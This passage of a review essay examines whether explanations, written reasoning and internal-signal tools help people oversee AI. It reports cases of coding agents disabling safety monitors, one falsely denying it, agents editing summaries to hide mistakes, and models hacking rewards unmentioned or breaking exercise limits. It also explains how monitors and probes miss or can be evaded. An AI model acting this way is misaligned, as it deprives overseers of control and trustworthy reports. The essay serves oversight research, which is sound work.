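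With 19 participants, the experiment had too little statistical power to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. The recorded increase was about 25%, compared with 37% for the screen as a whole. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations helped anyone reject an unsafe dose. An experienced physician may recognise such a dose without knowing why a machine suggested it, but a subtle bias like the one Jabbour's team planted is harder to notice.

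### Unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested what people do when a model is given cases unlike its training data. Two of their tasks were to predict whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They trained the models for these tasks on older defendants and used defendants in their teens and early twenties as the unfamiliar cases. For a third task, guessing people's professions from short biographies, they trained the model on the longer biographies and used the shortest as the unfamiliar cases.

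| Task | AI's accuracy, familiar cases | AI's accuracy, unfamiliar cases | People without AI, familiar cases | People without AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

Each task had 1,296 online participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. On the two crime tasks, people's answers matched the AI's wrong predictions less often in unfamiliar cases, although this difference was significant only in some groups on the reoffending task. There was no such improvement on the biography task.

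The seemingly encouraging crime results don't show that people detected the AI's errors. On the pretrial task, agreement also fell among people who never saw the AI's predictions, for whom "agreeing" just meant making the same guess. In unfamiliar cases, people who saw the predictions and explanations while deciding agreed with more of the wrong predictions than people who got no help.

Some participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. This did not reduce their agreement with wrong predictions, though on the crime tasks they considered the AI's help more useful than people with fixed explanations did. They were also more likely to name characteristics such as age or race as important to their decisions. An engineer might change inputs this way to test a suspected spurious cue, but participants like the one in a pilot study who said, "I know how it works,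 but I don't know what I should do," had no particular suspicion to test.

Liu and colleagues did not include a group that saw predictions without explanations, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that Chiang and Yin, in another experiment on unfamiliar cases, found that people relied on the AI more when it was less accurate. One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases can be hard for people as well as the model. Liu's team suspect this happened with the shortest biographies, which gave people too little text to judge confidently for themselves.

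Explanations helped more when people had to decide where a model should be used at all. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to choose keywords marking the comments on which a moderation model could be trusted to detect toxic content. Explanations helped the workers find these keywords more efficiently. When the model was trained on data from the same community, the resulting rules made its decisions more precise than using the model alone or keyword rules without AI. The rules also improved the precision of a model trained on other data, but it was no better than keywords alone, so the best decision would have been not to use it.

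### A system that stops working

The participants in these experiments faced unfamiliar cases or a fixed bias. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a system that deteriorated while doctors and medical students were using it. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year students, listened to 40 heart recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. They had been told that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests. It correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also did not match the sound.

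The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so the doctors rejected 58% of its wrong answers and accepted 42%. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

Half of the doctors had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. Their initial diagnoses did not become less accurate, but they often replaced correct ones with the AI's wrong answers. In the last block their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for doctors who saw the AI's answer first. They also lost confidence in their own diagnoses sooner than they lost trust in the AI. A doctor who starts to disagree with a usually reliable AI may take this as a sign that their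 own judgment is getting worse.

Of the experiments described here, this one most closely resembles an unforeseen failure in medical use, but it did not test explanations. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that explanations or signs of uncertainty might help doctors notice a malfunction. Fatigue may also have contributed to the decline, since every participant completed the four blocks in the same order. Real systems rarely fall to 0% accuracy in one sitting, and a slower drop would probably be harder to notice.

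*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbot help that gave people an answer, instructions for working it out, or both. People who had come to rely on direct answers did worse when the chatbot later gave wrong guidance. The instructions taught people how to solve a problem, which is different from explaining why a model produced an output.

Believing that a machine made a decision can be enough to discourage people from correcting it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers reviewed an unfairly harsh grade. They were less likely to correct it if they thought an AI had given it. Teachers could recognise the error from the student's work, so a lack of explanation can't fully account for their reluctance.

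### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Explanations have a better record when they let people verify an answer quickly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they expect to gain. Overreliance is then partly a choice to save effort and not just a fixed mental bias. A simple version of this account is that an overseer checks an output when

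p × L > C

where p is the probability the overseer assigns to an error, L is the loss if the error gets through and C is the cost of checking. Suppose an error takes 200 minutes to put right. If the only way to check is to redo the task in 10 minutes, checking is worthwhile only when p is above 5%. If an explanation reduces the check to one minute, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5%.

This difference is especially useful in a changing environment, because p is the overseer's estimate of the error rate and may be out of date. Suppose the true error rate has risen from 1% to 20% without anyone noticing. An overseer who still believes it is 1% will spend one minute on each output, though not ten, and so may discover the change.

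Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from an AI that sometimes made mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes the results. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze let people see where the route crossed a wall. This reduced overreliance, most clearly on the hardest mazes, but made no difference on easy ones. Written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because checking them was as much work as solving the maze.

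The highlighted route is an unusual kind of explanation because it shows the AI's answer rather than how the AI chose it. People can compare the route with the maze itself. This helps when a fault is unforeseen, since a route through a wall is wrong whatever caused the mistake. A heat map over an X-ray, by contrast, shows which areas affected the prediction, but the clinician still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia.

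Kim and colleagues found that links to sources made people less likely to accept a language model's wrong answers and more likely to accept its correct ones. Links let readers compare a claim with its source without researching the whole question. The benefit depends on whether the sources are relevant and whether people open them.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people without special training inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. Those shown explanations with the AI's predictions were more precise than those shown only the predictions, meaning that a larger share of the products they rejected were defective. They did not take longer, with median decision times averaging 4.50 seconds per image, compared with 4.61 for the group without explanations. An inspector who knows where to look can often see for themselves whether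 a product has a defect.

These experiments used ordinary errors, but the mechanism should extend to new ones as long as the overseer can still recognise a correct answer. Overseers can't do this in many of the tasks that raise concern about AI. For example, nobody can tell by looking at a defendant whether that person will reoffend, even with an explanation of the risk score. Doctors facing a new disease may have the same problem until they learn more about it.

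### Explanations of unfairness

An overseer may want to know whether a system treats groups of people differently, which is hard to see in any one output. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that explanations of bias made people's own decisions fairer. Their 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates based on real criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

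For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the added charts. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60%. If the charts caused the further drop, they made people more even-handed without making them less accurate, which would be valuable to public agencies.

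However, the different numbers of decisions may explain the improvement. Someone who makes 8 decisions judges only 4 candidates from each group, so a single mistake changes their accuracy for that group by 25 points. If everyone had a 60% chance of being right about any candidate, regardless of race, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap in accuracy between the groups of about 27 points with 4 decisions per group, 19 with 8 and 14 with 16. The reported gaps fall in nearly the same way. The team ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly, but this calculation suggests that they could account for most or all of the effect.

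Daish and colleagues also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts. The 45% is surprising because half the candidates had reoffended, and in a balanced set, a person who is right more than half the time overall must also be right in more than half of any denials they make. Overall accuracy was 60%, so the 45% average may reflect how the researchers scored people who denied parole to few candidates or none.

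The researchers made the AI's recommendations right exactly half the time and generated the bias charts at random, so the charts contained no clue to which recommendations were wrong. At most, the charts could have reminded people to think about fairness. The experiment therefore did not test whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations. People followed the AI's advice 59% of the time without charts and 57% with them, a difference that was not significant.

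Explanations can also give false reassurance about bias. ScienceBlog describes an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga in which an AI guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override it. Explanations did not make their decisions more accurate or fairer. When an explanation highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, participants tended to assume the AI had no gender bias. But an unfair model can still rely mostly on relevant words, and those words can be related to gender.

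An explanation that reveals unfairness helps only if the overseer looks at it. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted the risk of default. When they saw that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, they were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations hid demographic details or were presented as purely financial information. An organisation that rewards its overseers for speed or profit may give them a reason to avoid explanations that would reveal problems.

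### How far the experiments apply to new faults

Recent reviews suggest that explanations can help, but not reliably. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) covers 22 experiments on whether people follow correct AI advice and reject wrong advice. Interventions, including explanations, helped in 7, hurt in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. These counts don't account for the size of the effects or the quality of the experiments. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, who have less knowledge to check an explanation against than trained overseers would.

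*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several studies linked explanations based on similar examples or medical concepts to better objective results as well as more favorable opinions from clinicians. Studies of attribution more often found that clinicians liked the explanations, but the effects on their decisions were less clear. The reviewers consider the evidence methodologically fragile. Nagendran's results are also a reason to be especially wary of ratings, since doctors' ratings did not match what they had looked at.

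Most of this research concerns everyday errors. The main experiments described here differ in what went wrong and in whether they can isolate the effect of explanations:

| Experiment | What was wrong with the AI | Did researchers compare advice with and without explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | A hidden bias | Yes |
| Lai and colleagues | Training on data from elsewhere | Yes, for choosing where to trust the model |
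| Liu and colleagues | Lower accuracy on unfamiliar cases | No, all visible predictions had explanations |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Accuracy that fell to zero | No, there were no explanations |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Invented unsafe doses | No, everyone saw explanations |
| Khanna and colleagues | Ordinary errors | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary errors | Yes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Ordinary errors | Yes |
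| Daish and colleagues | Advice that was right half the time by design | Yes |

Jabbour's experiment is therefore the best evidence on whether an explanation helps a professional catch a fault that nobody has mentioned, and the benefit was small and uncertain. But each participant saw only three biased predictions, with no feedback on whether they were right. Participants might have recognised the pattern after seeing thirty. None of the clinician experiments in the table compared advice with and without explanations while a previously working system began to fail.

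## Written reasoning and internal signals in language models

The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had only a heat map to warn them of a model's bias. Overseers of a language model can usually read much more. Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an agent may write many pages of it during one task. An overseer can also ask the model afterwards why it did something, and developers can measure its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Feature attribution works on language models too, but a score for each word of a prompt is little help with a task that takes thousands of steps.

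A model's written reasoning becomes input for the text it generates next, so the reasoning can shape the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives another reason to expect the reasoning to be revealing. During training, developers reward the final answer and mostly leave the reasoning ungraded, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor, often a second language model, can check the reasoning and flag suspicious passages for a person to review.

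An account that the model gives after the behaviour, which Afroogh and colleagues call a self-explanation, is weaker evidence because nothing ensures that it matches what produced the behaviour. Internal activity is part of the computation itself, but it consists of thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word, which somebody has to interpret.

### Testing written reasoning with a hint

A model's written reasoning can look complete and still leave out what produced the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

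Some switches happen by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model chooses C 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. If the hint only moves answers towards C, it accounts for 40 of every 60 C answers, and the model would have given the other 20 anyway. Even perfectly faithful reasoning would cite the hint as a cause in only two thirds of the C answers. Researchers have to correct for this before they call reasoning unfaithful for leaving out the hint.

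Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to test whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The team also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them collect points without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

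These rates describe models from early 2025, and they are less worrying than they sound because a model can follow a hint without any intermediate steps, so it has no need to write about it. When a harmful act requires long planning, it is harder for a model to carry it out without writing down some of the plan. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes a change of view along these lines among researchers, who used to dismiss written reasoning as often unfaithful and now treat it as a useful tool worth preserving.

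### What monitors can predict from reasoning

Written reasoning may be enough for oversight if it lets a monitor predict the behaviour that matters, even if it doesn't reveal every influence on an answer. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements. GPT-6 Astra performed a task, and a monitor based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. Some were hint-type questions, which asked whether a change to the prompt had influenced the answer. Others asked which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated on a programming task.

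OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that recognises 80% of the cases with the behaviour and 90% of the cases without it scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0. One that flags cases at random with 50% probability scores 0.25.

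Monitors that could read Astra's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI says this is mainly because Astra tends to write less, and sometimes almost nothing. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap closed.

The gap remained on a set of health questions in which the researchers added a patient's opinion to the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an overseer who read only the reasoning could have missed an influence that the answer disclosed.

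OpenAI found that longer reasoning generally gave the monitors more evidence. Chen, Benton and colleagues had found that reasoning that left out a hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI varied how much a model reasoned, while the earlier team compared responses in the same setting. Still, an overseer can't assume that long reasoning is complete.

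The more serious limitation for unforeseen conditions is that the monitor in these tests had something specific to look for, because someone had written the question and knew the right answer. Looking for any kind of trouble in an agent's work is harder, and the test scores don't show how well a monitor would do it.

A model may mention a rule in its reasoning and still break it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a group of runs that were especially likely to lead it out of bounds, Astra's reasoning always considered the limits of the exercise, but Astra often broke them anyway. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly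 ruled out using it. The clearer instruction made far more difference than Astra's own reasoning about those limits. However, Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real system.

A model's written reasoning can also differ from its actions. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises a UK AISI experiment in which models took over work that already contained sabotage. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and in 65% of those cases its reasoning did not match its output, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers asked afterwards, every model identified all the sabotage transcripts as tests, so it is uncertain how often this would happen in ordinary work.

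OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, since a model that can't control the form of its written reasoning probably can't control what that reasoning reveals. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI had not found the cause. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores even higher than the models that came after it. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

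### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Monitoring works only while the reasoning stays informative, and training can make it less so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended, also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage Cheng quotes, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. An overseer who counted these terms would have concluded that reward hacking was declining.

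Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, though it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Google could detect the change only because it could recognise hacks from the solutions themselves. An overseer who relies on written reasoning also needs an independent measure of behaviour, because a model that merely stops mentioning its hacks will appear to have improved.

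Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why penalties can have this effect. Suppose breaking a rule earns a model g extra points, a monitor detects violations with probability d, and each detection costs k points. Training then favours the violation whenever

g > d × k

If a violation adds 10 to a model's reward and getting caught subtracts 50, a monitor that catches 30% of violations creates an expected penalty of 15, which exceeds the gain. If the monitor catches only 10%, the expected penalty falls to 5 and violations raise the expected reward. Training can therefore raise the reward by making violations rarer or harder to detect, and the penalty alone does not determine which will happen. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the underlying incentive.

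According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. The drawback is that developers who find a problem through a model's reasoning can't simply penalise what the monitor flagged. They have to repair the training tasks or find another remedy.

### An agent that denied removing its monitor

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 allow a comparison between what agents wrote while they worked and what they reported afterwards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post any messages there. The agent first decided that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts, but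 later decided that it did and had the alerts switched off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

On 6 October, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of a program from an existing example. Another agent had already warned it never to disable the safety monitor. When Astra delegated the work to a subagent, it weakened this requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example. Astra and the subagent then treated the monitor as optional. Astra reported the work as finished without mentioning this. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not.

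OpenAI discovered both incidents on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). No automatic safeguard stopped the work, and OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately alerts its security team.

Astra's answer was worse for the user than no explanation, because it was specific, relevant and false. The record of the work was much more useful. It showed that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them, in the words of OpenAI's statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. An overseer could also have checked the program itself, which takes little time once somebody thinks to do it.

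But the record did not show why the agents acted as they did. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have been "benign" over-persistence but admits that it has no satisfying explanation. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to avoid it, and what the agents wrote is consistent with either. The right intervention depends on which is true, since clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would be a poor remedy for a tendency to avoid oversight.

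According to Help Net Security, OpenAI plans to build pairs of tests that could show whether agents drop a safety monitor more readily than some other component. It also plans to rerun agents many times from the same point and examine their internal activity. In both cases, OpenAI would experiment on the models rather than ask them for their reasons.

### Probes for a named concern

The simplest way to read a model's internal activity is a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates how likely it is that something specific is going on, such as deception:

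p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's internal activity at one layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability. As in concept-based explanations, researchers choose the w and b that best separate examples with and without deception.

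Suppose h has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the trained probe has w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. A real h has thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes little enough compute to run while the model works. Unlike a monitor that reads reasoning, a probe can also produce a warning when the model writes nothing.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive responses from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in these tests. This is encouraging for changing environments, because the test situations differed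 a good deal from the training examples.

Even so, the researchers did not consider the probes a robust defence. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false.

A probe for deception may transfer to new kinds of deception and still miss a new kind of problem. The weights w pick out a single direction in the model's internal activity, and the probe is blind to any change at right angles to it. In the small example, suppose a new fault adds (1, 3) to h, which becomes (3, 4). The model's internal activity has changed a lot, but w·h + b = 4.5 − 2 − 1 = 1.5, as before, and p is still 0.82. In general, if a fault adds u to h and w·u = 0, then

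σ(w·(h + u) + b) = σ(w·h + b)

Training does not teach a probe to detect a fault that was missing from its examples. The probe may still respond to the new fault a little, since the fault's direction in the model's activations need not be exactly orthogonal to the one the probe detects. Even if overseers added a probe for every danger they could name, they would have none for dangers they had not anticipated. A probe can also learn a spurious cue. If the deceptive training examples are mostly about money, it may partly detect talk of money.

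### Tools that describe what they find

A sparse autoencoder, which needs no named concern, approximates the model's internal activity as a sum of learned components:

h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dₖ is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned from a large amount of text, each aₖ measures how strongly that pattern is present, and c is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation but keeps most of the aₖ at zero, so only a few of the many thousands of patterns account for any piece of text. To find out what a pattern represents, researchers look at the texts in which it is strongest, or use a language model to generate a possible label.

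Sparse autoencoders can show overseers patterns in a model's internal signals that nobody expected. However, their approximation of those signals always loses something, and the lost part may contain the fault. The labels given to the patterns can also be wrong or too vague. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, found that these patterns were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests. A probe is therefore usually the better choice when overseers already know what to look for.

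*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool called an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An overseer can ask it open questions in ordinary language, such as what goal the other model is pursuing. But the oracle's answers are also text generated by a language model, so they could be plausible but wrong, just like a model's explanations of itself.

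Audits of models with planted faults test how much these tools help people who don't know which fault to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. Four teams, who knew only that the model had a hidden objective, had three days to find it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed.

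This is one of the best results for internal signals, but the three successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internal activity. The training data contained documents describing the grading errors, so the experiment doesn't show how the teams would have done with the internal activity alone. When a fault arises because the environment has changed, the training data may contain no such documents.

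The larger test in *AuditBench* (2026) was less favourable. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools for reading internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other language models to generate varied prompts for the suspect model. Some tools that gave good results on their own did not improve the agent's investigations. The investigator has to recognise which clue is useful, much as the clinicians had to recognise that highlighted bones were a bad sign.

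Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what an audit should find, but in a real audit they do not. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see which internal patterns had grown stronger during training. Several related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was becoming better at recognising tests. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in the tests had partly depended on them. The researchers already had reason to suspect that the model recognised tests, because it had often written that it seemed to be in one.

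### Reconstructing what agents did

Most of these methods apply to one model at one moment. A long task may involve several agents that hand work to one another, and the harmful step can depend on something another agent wrote hours before. In the incident of 6 October, the decisive change was a few words in a handover message that weakened a warning. An overseer who read only the subagent's reasoning would have found an agent following its instructions. Finding the origin of the fault required both the original warning and the weakened version.

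OpenAI describes a monitor for long tasks that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of each action on its own. It can pause the session and alert the user, who looks more closely and decides whether the work should continue. The user can then intervene before the task is over, but still needs a usable record to review.

The agents' own summaries cannot safely replace that record. Models often condense their earlier work to continue a long task, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that some altered these summaries to hide mistakes. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI detected such behaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra. In one case, an agent that could not find some historical data proposed to invent plausible values and tell the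 user only if asked. These rates are low, but a long task can involve many summaries. If each summary had an independent 2.15% chance of a problem, a task with 20 summaries would have about a 35% chance of at least one problem.

A record of a single task can also be too narrow. Mediafax also describes models in training that used an internal software store to leave notes for other runs. An investigator who saw only one run would have found an agent using information with no visible source. Tracing such information requires logs of shared systems, kept where the agents cannot edit them.

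A good record also lets overseers experiment. For example, an engineer could restart an agent from the point just before a handover, 50 times with the original warning and 50 times with the weakened wording. If the agent removed the monitor twice in the first set and 20 times in the second, the wording would very probably be a large part of the cause. The engineer could conclude this without trusting anything the agent wrote about its reasons.

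OpenAI uses recorded work in a similar way to test new models before release. For the Astra system card, it took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, restored the conversation and files, and had each model produce a new final turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Because the tasks were recorded under past conditions, this kind of test can miss problems that appear only under new ones.

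After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' part in the attack separately from OpenAI. Outside investigators depend even more on records, because they were not there when the agents acted and cannot assume that the developer's account is complete.

Few overseers have time to read everything that agents produce, and a complete log is of little use if nobody can find what they need in it. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about code written by AI. One wanted what the study calls operational explainability, which means that people need not understand every line but must be able to diagnose the system and reconstruct what happened when necessary, using logs, visualisations and summaries at different levels of detail. Another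 thought the requirement should depend on the stakes. A prototype that a team will soon discard may need no close understanding, while a database migration requires people to understand every statement before it runs, because reconstructing what happened may not recover the data.

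## Noticing new problems without explanations

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI system they cannot explain, as long as they have tested it well and keep checking its results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, call their version of this view computational reliabilism. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses in a way nobody can follow. Doctors are still justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, meaning that most of its results are trustworthy. The evidence for reliability is that developers have checked the program against known answers and experimental data, its results don't depend on quirks of the model, similar programs have a good record, and experts endorse it.

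Durán and Jongsma also think that post hoc explanations just give doctors something else they need a reason to trust, since the program that draws a heat map is usually opaque too. This is a fair objection to heat maps, but it doesn't apply to a scorecard that people can read, or to a test in which an overseer swaps a marker on an X-ray and watches the prediction change.

Buijsman summarises two arguments. The philosopher Alex John London points out that people explain their own decisions imperfectly and that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain, more patients will have missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Another philosopher, Krishnan, argues that overseers can find discrimination by looking at outcomes. For example, they can see that a model misses 20% of sepsis cases in women and 10%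 in men without knowing the cause.

Reliability in this sense requires more than accuracy. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a 2016 classifier that sorted ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an AUC of 0.954. He considers it unreliable because facial traits are no basis for believing that somebody is a criminal. Experts could reject this model without an explanation because faces were its only input. But nobody could object to the COVID-19 X-ray models' use of side markers before finding out about it, and saliency maps helped reveal it. Expert judgments of reliability can therefore depend on explanations. Durán and Jongsma come close to admitting this when they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim.

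Durán and Jongsma do not think that a reliable result settles what to do. If an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics immediately and others will wait for symptoms, to spare the baby side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021). In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma agreed that it is still an open question how much weight such results should have in treatment.

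### What outcome data miss

An overseer who trusts a system for its reliability has to keep measuring that reliability, usually by comparing predictions with outcomes. Outcomes often arrive late, and the total error can hide a problem that affects few people, as it did when the operating rooms were swapped. A model's failure on patients with a rare new disease may be obvious once the overseer looks at those patients separately, but the overseer has to know how to pick them out.

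Outcomes also change when people act on predictions. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients who set off a sepsis alert would develop sepsis without treatment, and staff prevent it in 20 of those 30. The records then show only 10 correct alerts. If staff become better at prevention, the model will appear to get worse.

The definition of an outcome can change too. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) and its supplement describe many ways in which hospital data shift. In one example, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight when the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. An overseer who compared a model's predictions with these records would have seen its accuracy change suddenly, even if the patients were the same.

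Knowing what has changed in a hospital can be as useful as knowing how a model works. In one example from Finlayson and colleagues, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to new record-keeping software. The software stored the same measurements differently, and the researchers fixed the problem by adjusting the input data. Finlayson and colleagues want frontline staff to report new equipment, codes and routines to a committee, which can then recheck the affected models, though this depends on somebody in the hospital knowing about the change.

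### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

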